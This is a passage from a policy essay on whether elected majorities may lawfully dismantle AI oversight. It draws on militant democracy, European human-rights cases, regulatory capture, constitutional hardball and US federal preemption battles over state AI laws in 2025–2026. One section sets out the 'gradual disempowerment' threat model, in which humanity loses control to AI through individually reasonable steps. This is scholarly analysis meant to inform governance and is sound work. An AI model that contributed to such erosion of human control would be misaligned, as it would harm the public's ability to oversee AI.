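The case is weaker in another respect. Mill was discussing a contract, and a court can free the slave by refusing to enforce it. A court could likewise refuse to enforce Government C's ten-year bar. But if a country has lost control of AI because nobody in government understands the systems any more, declaring the loss void will not restore that knowledge. Mill's argument also doesn't apply to most deregulation, which is closer to taking a job with a long notice period than to slavery.

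### Democracies that refuse to abolish themselves

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), the political scientist Karl Loewenstein argued that a democracy may defend itself against people who use its freedoms to destroy it. Loewenstein had left Germany after the Nazis took power. He saw fascism as a technique for gaining power more than an ideology, and thought it succeeded because democracies gave their enemies free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament.

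Loewenstein's main cautionary example was the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars. An emergency decree banned political uniforms there for less than two months in 1932, but state governments with very different politics had to enforce it, and it failed. After the 1930 elections, any constitutional amendment against the extremists needed their votes. Loewenstein wanted democracies to pass laws against each fascist tactic and, if necessary, to suspend fundamental rights temporarily. He admitted that this might violate the principles it was meant to save.

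In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. The vote was hardly free, since Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. But the Act followed the form of a constitutional amendment and was due to expire after four years. By then Germany had no independent parliament to refuse a renewal, and the regime renewed it. An expiry date on a cut in AI oversight is likewise useful only if somebody can still act when the date arrives.

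West Germany's 1949 constitution prohibited amendments to some principles, including human dignity and democracy. The political theorist Benjamin Schupmann counts such provisions as one of three features of militant democracy, along with restrictions on political rights and a constitutional court with the final say. People who want to protect AI oversight do not need to restrict political rights. They can let a party campaign against every existing AI rule and still hold that some of its decisions would be invalid if it won.

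*Democracy constrained or militant* (Croce, 2024) criticises Loewenstein's theory as a form of conservatism that can itself damage democracy. *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* (Ginsburg and Huq, 2018) raises a more practical problem, which is that the old techniques may not work when a democracy declines slowly, through many small steps. Loewenstein could tell lawmakers to ban private armies because they were easy to see, but a country that loses its AI testers through a hiring freeze has no comparable enemy to ban.

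### The duty to protect life

Human rights law limits elected governments differently, by requiring them to act. The leading case on dangerous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). People had built a slum without permission next to a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts appointed by a local court reported that the tip had no system for collecting methane and could explode. The city council opposed a recommendation to bring the tip up to standard and later opposed closing it temporarily. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and buried about ten homes under refuse. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each.

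The European Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That article requires states to have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and provide ways of finding faults. Turkey already had safety rules for rubbish tips but had failed to apply them, much as Government B keeps its licensing rule but lets the testing collapse.

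The judges also said that states have wide discretion in difficult social and technical matters, and that it was not the Court's task to choose the best policy for Istanbul's slums. Turkey lost because a gas-extraction system would have worked without taking an excessive share of public resources. The Court added that warning the residents would not have been enough without practical measures to protect them. Informed consent therefore has a limit here, because a government that openly describes a deadly and preventable danger still has to do something about it.

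Twenty years later the Court extended this kind of duty to climate change in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), which an association of older Swiss women and four individuals had brought. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had not set quantified national limits on greenhouse gas emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had not acted in good time. The Court allowed governments little discretion over whether to commit to combating climate change and what goals to set, but wide discretion over how to reach them. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, a summary by an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, notes that the Court did not rule on the right to life. The Court also rejected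 the four individuals' claims as inadmissible.

The Swiss case is a harder test of majority rule than the Turkish one. The Istanbul explosion was not the result of a vote, but Swiss voters had narrowly rejected a stricter emissions law in a 2021 referendum. The judgment held the state to its duty despite that vote. It is unclear how much the judgment will change. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* explains that a committee representing the member governments supervises how Switzerland carries it out, and International IDEA classed the Swiss government's response in August 2024 as "resistant".

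An AI case would be harder than either. The Turkish authorities had a report that described the danger and regulations that said how to deal with it, and the climate judges could rely on decades of research. If a court had to decide whether releasing a frontier model is a dangerous activity, it would find that experts disagree about how large the danger is, and even about whether it exists. A state can also leave the Convention by giving six months' notice, so a determined majority can escape even this duty.

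### Losing control through reasonable steps

The threats discussed so far come from decisions that somebody could in principle forbid. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control without ever making such a decision. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people direct them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even between elections.

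AI could remove the state's dependence on its citizens. A company replaces its staff with cheaper AI systems, and its competitors have to follow. The government begins to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of wages. Ministries automate their paperwork to save money, and the police automate surveillance to reduce crime. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no AI system has to disobey anyone. Eventually, the state can function without its citizens' work or cooperation, so it no longer loses much by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and answer less to their taxpayers.

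Kulveit and colleagues also explain why correcting one problem can worsen another. If the state supports displaced workers with money from AI profits, they can pay their rent, but they then depend on the state more than it depends on them. People might keep voting while AI systems draft the laws and advise politicians on what they mean, until elections no longer affect the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

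This is a theoretical forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how far the process has gone, and they leave it to future research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger. The most doubtful step in the argument is that a state that does not need people's work will stop serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway has grown rich on oil and remains a democracy. These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and every existing state still relies on human workers, police and soldiers.

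Critics have challenged the argument's assumptions and its vagueness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, or people resist being replaced, one step may not lead to the next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously but says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI.

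Other papers have tried to develop the argument. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is also speculative. It describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay. They delegate more decisions to AI, people lose practice in making them, and eventually nobody is able to challenge the results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is closer to observation, because it studies how people use AI models. It suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may express values that people working alone would not have chosen. Evidence about individual users could show whether one of the early steps is happening, but it cannot show that a state has lost control.

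If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a list of forbidden decisions will not prevent the outcome, because no single step towards it is obviously wrong. A constitution might instead protect people's ability to regain influence they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A society that keeps such means could still recover after many bad decisions.

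### How small the protected core has to be

Anyone who wants to stop majorities from removing some kinds of oversight must say who decides which kinds. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament may not alter the "basic structure" of the constitution. The constitution does not use that phrase, so judges have had to decide what it covers. If judges did the same for AI oversight, a few unelected people could decide which AI rules a country may repeal. They would also have to judge technical risks that specialists disagree about.

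Both problems get worse as the core grows. The table compares four things that a constitution might protect.

| Protected content | What judges would have to decide | What an elected government could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| The power to legislate again | Whether a law stops later parliaments from acting on AI | Bind its successors, as Government C does |
| The power to stop a system | Whether some public body can order a shutdown and enforce it | Abolish the last such power |
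| An adequate testing agency | How many testers are enough, and how good they must be | Cut the agency below the judges' figure |
| A licence before release | How dangerous the models are | Repeal the licence, as Government A does |

Only the first two rows allow ordinary deregulation. Under them, a government could repeal every existing duty on AI developers as long as some public body could still stop a system and the next parliament could still pass new rules. Judges would mostly read statutes, which they are trained to do, and would not need to estimate the chance of a disaster. They would still need some evidence about whether a shutdown order could be enforced.

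This small core still departs from May's condition of neutrality, because a majority could create a power to stop AI systems but could not abolish the last such power. Its defenders can adapt Mill's argument and reply that the core protects the next majority's freedom to choose without favoring any particular choice. That protection must cover majorities that want laxer rules as well as those that want stricter ones. The core also allows countries to share power. EU members, for example, have agreed to common rules on AI, but they can change those rules together, and any member can leave the Union.

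The power to stop a system is hard to define. If the core required officials to be able to recall every copy of a model, governments could not allow open publication. Whether to allow it is a large policy choice that voters should be able to make. A weaker version requires only that the state can order anyone in its territory to stop running a system and can punish those who refuse. Some people would still run it secretly, as some people keep illegal weapons.

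Lock-in can also make a legal power useless without anyone abolishing it. A minister will never use her power to shut down an AI system if hospital patients would die within hours. Keeping the power usable would mean requiring backup systems and regular drills, and a court that ordered these would soon be setting budgets. A small core of protected oversight powers is easier to reconcile with democracy, but it gives little protection against the slow loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

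Government A passes this test if another law still allows officials to stop a model. Government C fails if its bar leaves later parliaments no effective way to regulate new models. Government B passes because it has abolished neither power, although its five remaining testers may never find out which model to stop. The parliament that wants to end oversight after its year of hearings may repeal the licence and close the agency, but it must leave somebody with the authority to stop a dangerous model.

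## The view that no neutral line can be drawn

A constitution that protects the last power to stop an AI system protects a power that an earlier parliament chose to create. Sceptics ask why that choice should be the standard, when the country once managed without the power and a later parliament might prefer to do so again. They suspect that anyone who says a country has lost oversight has already decided how much it should have had, and is calling a policy a "loss of control" only because they dislike it.

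### The baseline problem

Calling a change a loss of oversight requires a baseline, a level of oversight to compare it with. For the three invented governments, the baseline was a licensing rule in force and an agency with 100 testers. But suppose the previous parliament had created both only a month before the election, against the votes of the party that then won. If Government A repealed the rule, it would restore the law that had applied for all but one month of the country's history. Its opponents would call this a loss of oversight, and its supporters would call the licensing rule a brief mistake. The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about which baseline to use.

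American AI policy offers a real example. The Biden administration began restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers these restrictions the government effort closest to governing frontier AI. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and his officials founded the testing centre that became CAISI. Colorado's governor signed an AI law in May 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and in December told officials to challenge state AI laws, but state legislatures kept working on new ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

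| Starting point | What existed then | How 2026 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | No federal testing centre or reporting duty for frontier models, and few state AI laws | Oversight has grown |
| End of 2024 | Biden's order, the testing centre, chip controls and some state laws | Federal oversight has shrunk, while states have added laws |
| An ideal in which every frontier model needs a licence | The United States has never had this | Oversight has been inadequate all along, under both presidents |

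Supporters of Biden's order will want to start the comparison at the end of 2024 and its opponents at the beginning of 2022, and both can do so without misreporting anything.

Measuring from an ideal avoids choosing a date, but people then have to agree on the ideal. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law on fraud, injury and contracts is ready to govern AI, and that new technologies rarely need their own statutes. By that standard, Trump's revocation removed little that the country needed, while the state AI laws departed from the ideal. Public opinion is also hard to use as the baseline if AI systems help to shape it, as the Knight Institute essay argues.

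The result also depends on the level of government. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would preempt state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI". If such an Act also set national safety duties, it could reduce oversight in states with stricter rules and increase it in states with none.

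### How new rules can weaken public control

Sceptics argue that regulation, like deregulation, can take control away from the public. Someone who measures the erosion of oversight by counting repeals and budget cuts will miss this, because they will record every new rule as a gain.

One way this happens is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome, because a few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. Firms particularly want protection from new competitors, and Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. On his account, the board's closure freed the public from a regulator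 that served the airlines, though someone who counts rules would record it as a loss. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture often works through the industry's greater expertise, its influence over the agenda, and officials who move between government and industry, none of which requires bribery.

Suppose an AI licence costs a developer $20 million per model in tests and paperwork. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $40 million. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that rules can entrench large laboratories in this way, and proposes scaling the requirements to a model's capability. If the smaller company gives up, the public may lose a cheaper product. The licensing rule may also reduce the state's practical power, because a state that depends on two or three developers will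 hesitate to suspend any of their licences.

Ball observes that technology companies have rarely sought rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. He is more worried about lobbying by lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies, whose income AI threatens. A central AI regulator would give them all one office to lobby. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and that handing them to an agency takes a political decision away from elected politicians.

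Ball still wants some governance of frontier AI. He proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Whether this would increase or reduce oversight depends partly on how one weighs the new certification against the loss of those lawsuits.

In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), most AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society feared the opposite kind of capture, in which industry influence produces weak rules or none. Fewer shared Stigler's concern about excessive rules that protect established firms. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by shaping which issues get onto the agenda. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of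 general-purpose models, and most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The study therefore can't show which kind of capture is more common. But it does show why capture can be an argument against deregulation as well as regulation, since an industry can use its influence to get a rule either repealed or enacted.

New rules can also give the executive too much power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls this the inverse of capture, because the regulator becomes the threat, and says AI governance proposals rarely address it. A hypothetical Government D keeps the licensing rule and all 100 testers, and adds a law that lets a minister suspend any AI model without giving reasons or answering to a court. The number of rules rises from one to two, but the minister can now punish a developer for supporting the opposition, and voters have no way to find out.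 Such power over particular companies is already an issue in the United States, where the executive has placed restrictions on Anthropic's models.

A government can acquire similar discretion without passing a law like D's. Dickinson argues that when formal rulemaking becomes too slow, agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and harder for voters to control. Agencies can also deregulate informally by quietly ceasing to open cases, and it is as hard to hold them to account for this as for quiet threats to open cases.

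### The argument over constitutional hardball

American legal scholars have had a similar argument about another label. In *Constitutional Hardball*, Tushnet (2004) applied the title phrase to political tactics that are almost unquestionably lawful but strain the unwritten understandings on which government depends. His examples came from both parties and included Republican efforts to redraw electoral districts mid-decade and Democratic filibusters of George W. Bush's judicial nominees. As with lawful erosion, a court would usually find no violation.

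In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen (2018) claimed that both parties had used constitutional hardball since the mid-1990s, but that Republicans had done so more often and more aggressively. One of their main examples is the Republican Senate's refusal in 2016 to consider Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. They admitted that nobody can judge hardball from outside politics, and that their own politics might make them quicker to notice it on the right. They also knew of no good way to quantify it.

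In *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much* (2018), the law professor David Bernstein accepted that Republicans increasingly played hardball but doubted that they did so more than Democrats. He raised the baseline problem using government shutdowns, which Fishkin and Pozen treated as an important example of Republican hardball. Their period began in 1993, but by Bernstein's count, the government had already shut down nine times under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush after Democrats in Congress refused the president's demands.

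Bernstein also asked how to weigh one breach against another. Democrats blocked Miguel Estrada's nomination to an appeals court in 2003, long before Republicans blocked Garland's nomination to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court matters more, but the Estrada case may have weakened the norm that would have protected Garland. Anyone who compares AI records has the same difficulty, because there is no formula for weighing repealed state laws against a closed testing centre.

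Fishkin and Pozen (*Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, 2019) replied that two sides can both play hardball without playing it equally hard. They pointed to the shutdown that began in December 2018. Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government on previously negotiated budget terms, while Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall and had said on television that he would be proud to shut the government down. Only one side was using the shutdown to change the status quo. On earlier shutdowns, they said their claim covered only the past quarter-century and the pattern might have been different before then.

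This answer is convincing for one shutdown, because both parties had accepted the earlier budget. It is less convincing for 25 years of politics, where the total still depends on which incidents one counts and how one weighs them. Judgements about AI oversight are likewise more reliable for a single decision than for a president's whole record.

People can also use labels to discredit policies they oppose. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' complaints about regulatory capture, since the complaints seem to serve the companies' own interests. *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tactic of alleging "regulatory capture" to defeat a regulation. Opponents of a repeal can use "loss of control" in the same way. But a self-serving accusation can still be true, so a motive for making it is only a reason to check it carefully.

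### Clear cases and equal tests

A boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on either side. Fishkin and Pozen compare two tactics they call hardball. In one, a Senate majority drops the custom of letting senators block judicial nominees from their home states. In the other, election officials remove lawful voters from the rolls to help their party. Fishkin and Pozen doubt that anyone could draw a bright line between the two, but they still say the purge does far more damage to democracy.

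AI policy has clear cases too. A government that shortens a licence application from 40 pages to 20 can still oversee AI, but one that dismisses every tester, ends incident reporting and abolishes every power to stop a model cannot, whatever its reasons. Sceptics who accept this admit that "loss of oversight" describes something real. They can still reply that most actual disputes fall between these extremes, and that agreeing about the extremes does little to settle them.

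The objection about one-sided measurement is easier to answer, because each test can apply to new rules as well as to repeals. A licensing rule that only a two-thirds majority can repeal fails the reversibility test. A new licence may add little to the state's capacity if the agency relies on the largest developer to design and run its safety tests. Government D has plenty of capacity, but voters cannot judge how the minister uses her new power if she never has to explain herself. Sceptics are right to reject a count of repeals, but their objection does not rule out tests that are applied equally to new rules and repeals.

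### Asking what the state can still do

A baseline can also be functional, meaning that it measures whether the state can still do a particular thing. One such test is whether officials could learn within a month that a new model would help an amateur make a weapon, and take it off the market a week later. The answer for 2026 is the same whether the history starts in 2022 or 2024. A functional baseline also doesn't count rules that exist mainly on paper. Ball reports that the bureau enforcing the chip controls was underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems, so the controls may have added less oversight than their text suggests.

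To show that the state has lost an ability, one has to compare what it could do at two dates, since it may never have had the ability. An agency with 100 staff that can test 60 models a year can cover all 30 that developers release. If developers start releasing 120 a year, the same agency can test only half of them, even though nobody has repealed a rule or dismissed a tester. A sceptic will object that this comparison makes inaction look like deregulation and favours ever larger agencies. But a loss can occur without anyone being to blame, and parliament need not hire more testers if it decides that testing half the models is enough.

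The sceptics are right that somebody still has to choose which functions matter. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the next most common goal, beneficial use, came up in only seven. Someone who cares most about innovation might ask whether the state can still approve a useful model within a month. That ability is as reasonable to protect as the ability to stop a dangerous model, and a country might gain one while losing the other. Combining the two into a single score requires a political judgement about how much each matters.

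More specific claims are easier to settle. People of any party can check that the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 ended its duty to report safety tests to the federal government. They can still argue about whether the duty was worth having, and sceptics are right that no measurement will settle that argument.

Politicians could at least choose what to measure before they know which party the results will hurt. Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, recommends taking the power to draw electoral districts away from legislators and giving it to a politically neutral body, as most of the world does. Well before an election, a parliament could similarly ask its audit office to publish a list of functions to check. The parties would still argue over who runs the audit office, but they would have to approve the list without knowing which of them would be in power when the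 results came out.

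## Can reduced AI oversight be restored in practice?

A cut in oversight passes the reversibility test only if a later majority could realistically undo it in time. Early evidence is coming from the United States, where the Trump administration and its allies in Congress spent 2025 and 2026 trying to override state AI laws. In November 2026, voters changed the majority in both chambers.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

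The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most of its AI-specific rules come from the states. The federal government can therefore remove a lot of oversight at once through preemption, which means barring states from making or enforcing their own rules. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so opposition to the moratorium was not strictly partisan.

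The moratorium resembled Government C's ten-year bar, except that it would have bound the states and not later Congresses. A later Congress could have repealed it, but an ordinary repeal would have needed the president's signature, as well as 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster (blocking a vote by prolonging debate).

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt at preemption that November. Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill after resistance from both parties, and Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made any state whose AI laws officials judge "onerous" ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December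 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that an order cannot void a state law by itself, though it can withhold federal money from a state that keeps one. To have a law struck down, the task force has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law.

The White House also pressured state legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5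 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Pressure of this kind creates no legal obstacle, so Utah's legislators can still pass such a bill whenever they want to.

On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would have let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

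The most detailed proposal in Congress came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, but let them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads an AI safety group, calling the block on state laws a "generational mistake".

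According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's transparency and auditing duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, as would the authorities of CAISI, the testing centre. The freeze on state laws would have expired at the same time. Preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it, so states could then have enforced their old laws again, but with three years less experience and without the federal duties in place.

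The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a different approach. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. If the commission adopts the statement, courts will still have to decide whether its theory is right.

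Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published with the bill, explains that the clause is aimed at existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia's complaint that three years is a lifetime in AI fits the June draft, but Section 9 of the bill as introduced has no expiry date.

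The FRONTIER Act would also add oversight that the federal government lacks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers who disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. A state might therefore lose its own reporting law but be protected by a federal power to suspend models.

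Supporters of preemption see this exchange as an improvement. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the industry's trade group gave the example of state laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. One good national rule could give the public more control than several conflicting state rules. Whether the FRONTIER Act would do so depends partly on timing, since section 9 takes away state powers without waiting for the federal replacements. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked for this timing to change in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

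By September, the rest of the June draft had become 11 bills, all of which had cleared a House committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor. After the November election, Trahan announced a different version of the FRONTIER Act. Her 19 November summary made the federal rules a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

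After a year and a half of attempts, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Some oversight was lost, notably in Colorado, which rewrote its law in May before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. But most state rules had not been removed, so they did not need to be restored.

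### What the election changed

By Lau and colleagues' count on 1 December, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. These majorities are large by recent standards, but Democrats will still be four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

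The new majority can therefore stop preemption much more easily than it can restore federal oversight. It can stop a preemption bill by declining to schedule a vote. To restore the duty to report safety tests, which Biden's order created, it would have to pass a statute that Trump was willing to sign. Without such a statute, the duty will not return until a president wants to restore it. Trump revoked the order with one signature in January 2025, and his term ends in January 2029, so restoring the duty may take at least four years.

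Other executive measures, none of which needed a vote in Congress, will also stay in place after the election. Jones Walker lists Executive Order 14365 and its task force, the rules for government purchases of AI, the FTC's recent policy statements, and a June 2026 order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models.

The new majority will still have some useful powers. Its committee chairs can subpoena documents and question officials in public. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis, expects the chairs to ask how recent staffing and budget cuts have weakened the government's cybersecurity agency. Congress can also fund testers, or refuse to pay for lawsuits against state AI laws. A Democratic Senate can influence who sits on the FTC, which had only two members in August 2026.

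Hearings help the state find out what is happening, and funding for testers helps it judge what it finds. The third part of oversight, making developers change their models, takes legal authority, which Congress can rarely create without the president. Funding also needs his signature unless Congress overrides his veto, but he has more reason to compromise on a budget than on an AI bill because a failed budget shuts down much of the government.

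The outgoing Congress stays in office until January. Government funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Jones Walker warned that preemption could reappear in a bill that has to pass before the new members arrive. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass his package before the end of the year, as Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports. The same day, governors of both parties asked Congress to let them keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

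These obstacles make statutes hard to change, whether the change would restore oversight or reduce it. The filibuster and the veto favour existing law, so they would protect a new AI licensing rule from its opponents just as well. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026 and still could not pass preemption. Presidential orders, by contrast, are easy for any sitting president to change.

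### Devices that hold a cut in place

Some legal devices make restoring a rule harder than removing it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorises it. Passing that law will usually take 60 votes in the Senate, whereas 51 are enough to cancel the rule. May's condition of neutrality forbids this kind of unequal treatment.

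The effect can last for decades. In 2001 Congress used the Act to cancel a rule on workplace injuries from repetitive movements and heavy lifting, and the agency responsible has never issued another general rule on the subject. But the Act's bar on new rules that are "substantially the same" leaves agencies some room, because the phrase is vague and courts have done little to define it. In 2017 Congress cancelled a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. An earlier statute still required the Securities and Exchange Commission to have such a rule, so in 2020 the commission adopted a weaker one.

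The Congressional Review Act covers rules that agencies make, so Trump did not need it to revoke Biden's order. It would matter more if the FRONTIER Act became law, because an official would then have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. A later Congress and president could cancel those requirements. The official would still have to write new ones by law, as the securities regulators did, but the new requirements would have to differ from the ones Congress had rejected.

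Federal preemption locks in a cut in oversight differently, by taking away the states' power to fill a gap that Congress has left. Undoing it normally takes another federal statute. With an expiry date, the states get their power back if Congress does nothing. The June draft's three-year limit is therefore more important than it may look, and its absence from section 9 is a loss for anyone who values reversibility.

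Trahan's floor would avoid most of this lock-in, although someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state that required reports within five would clearly be more protective. A state with a five-day deadline but a shorter list of reportable incidents would be harder to classify, and developers could fight over its law in court for years.

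Trade treaties can also restrict a future government. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, bars each member country from demanding the source code of software owned by a person of another member country, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software in its territory. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they protect it from disclosure. All three governments must agree to change the clause, though any of them can leave the treaty on six months' notice.

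The clause does not stop the United States from inspecting American developers' code, because it protects only owners from the other two countries. It restricts Canada and Mexico more, since most of the frontier models sold there are American. Canada could face a trade dispute if it required every developer to hand over its code before release. It could probably still test how a model behaves, which does not require the source code, and it could demand the code after an accident. It is unsettled whether the clause covers a model's weights. The clause therefore restricts AI oversight less than critics of such clauses sometimes fear, but it could block a standing duty to disclose code.

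### Derivatives from 2000 to 2010

American financial regulation provides an example of a cut that Congress later reversed. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks trade many derivatives privately, or "over the counter", instead of on an exchange. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether this market needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator objected, and Congress temporarily stopped her agency from acting.

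On 21 December 2000, President Bill Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which Congress had attached to a large spending bill. The Act exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between sophisticated parties from federal oversight. It also overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that take bets on prices, that might otherwise have applied to some of these contracts. Over the next seven and a half years, the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide grew from about $95 trillion to $673 trillion.

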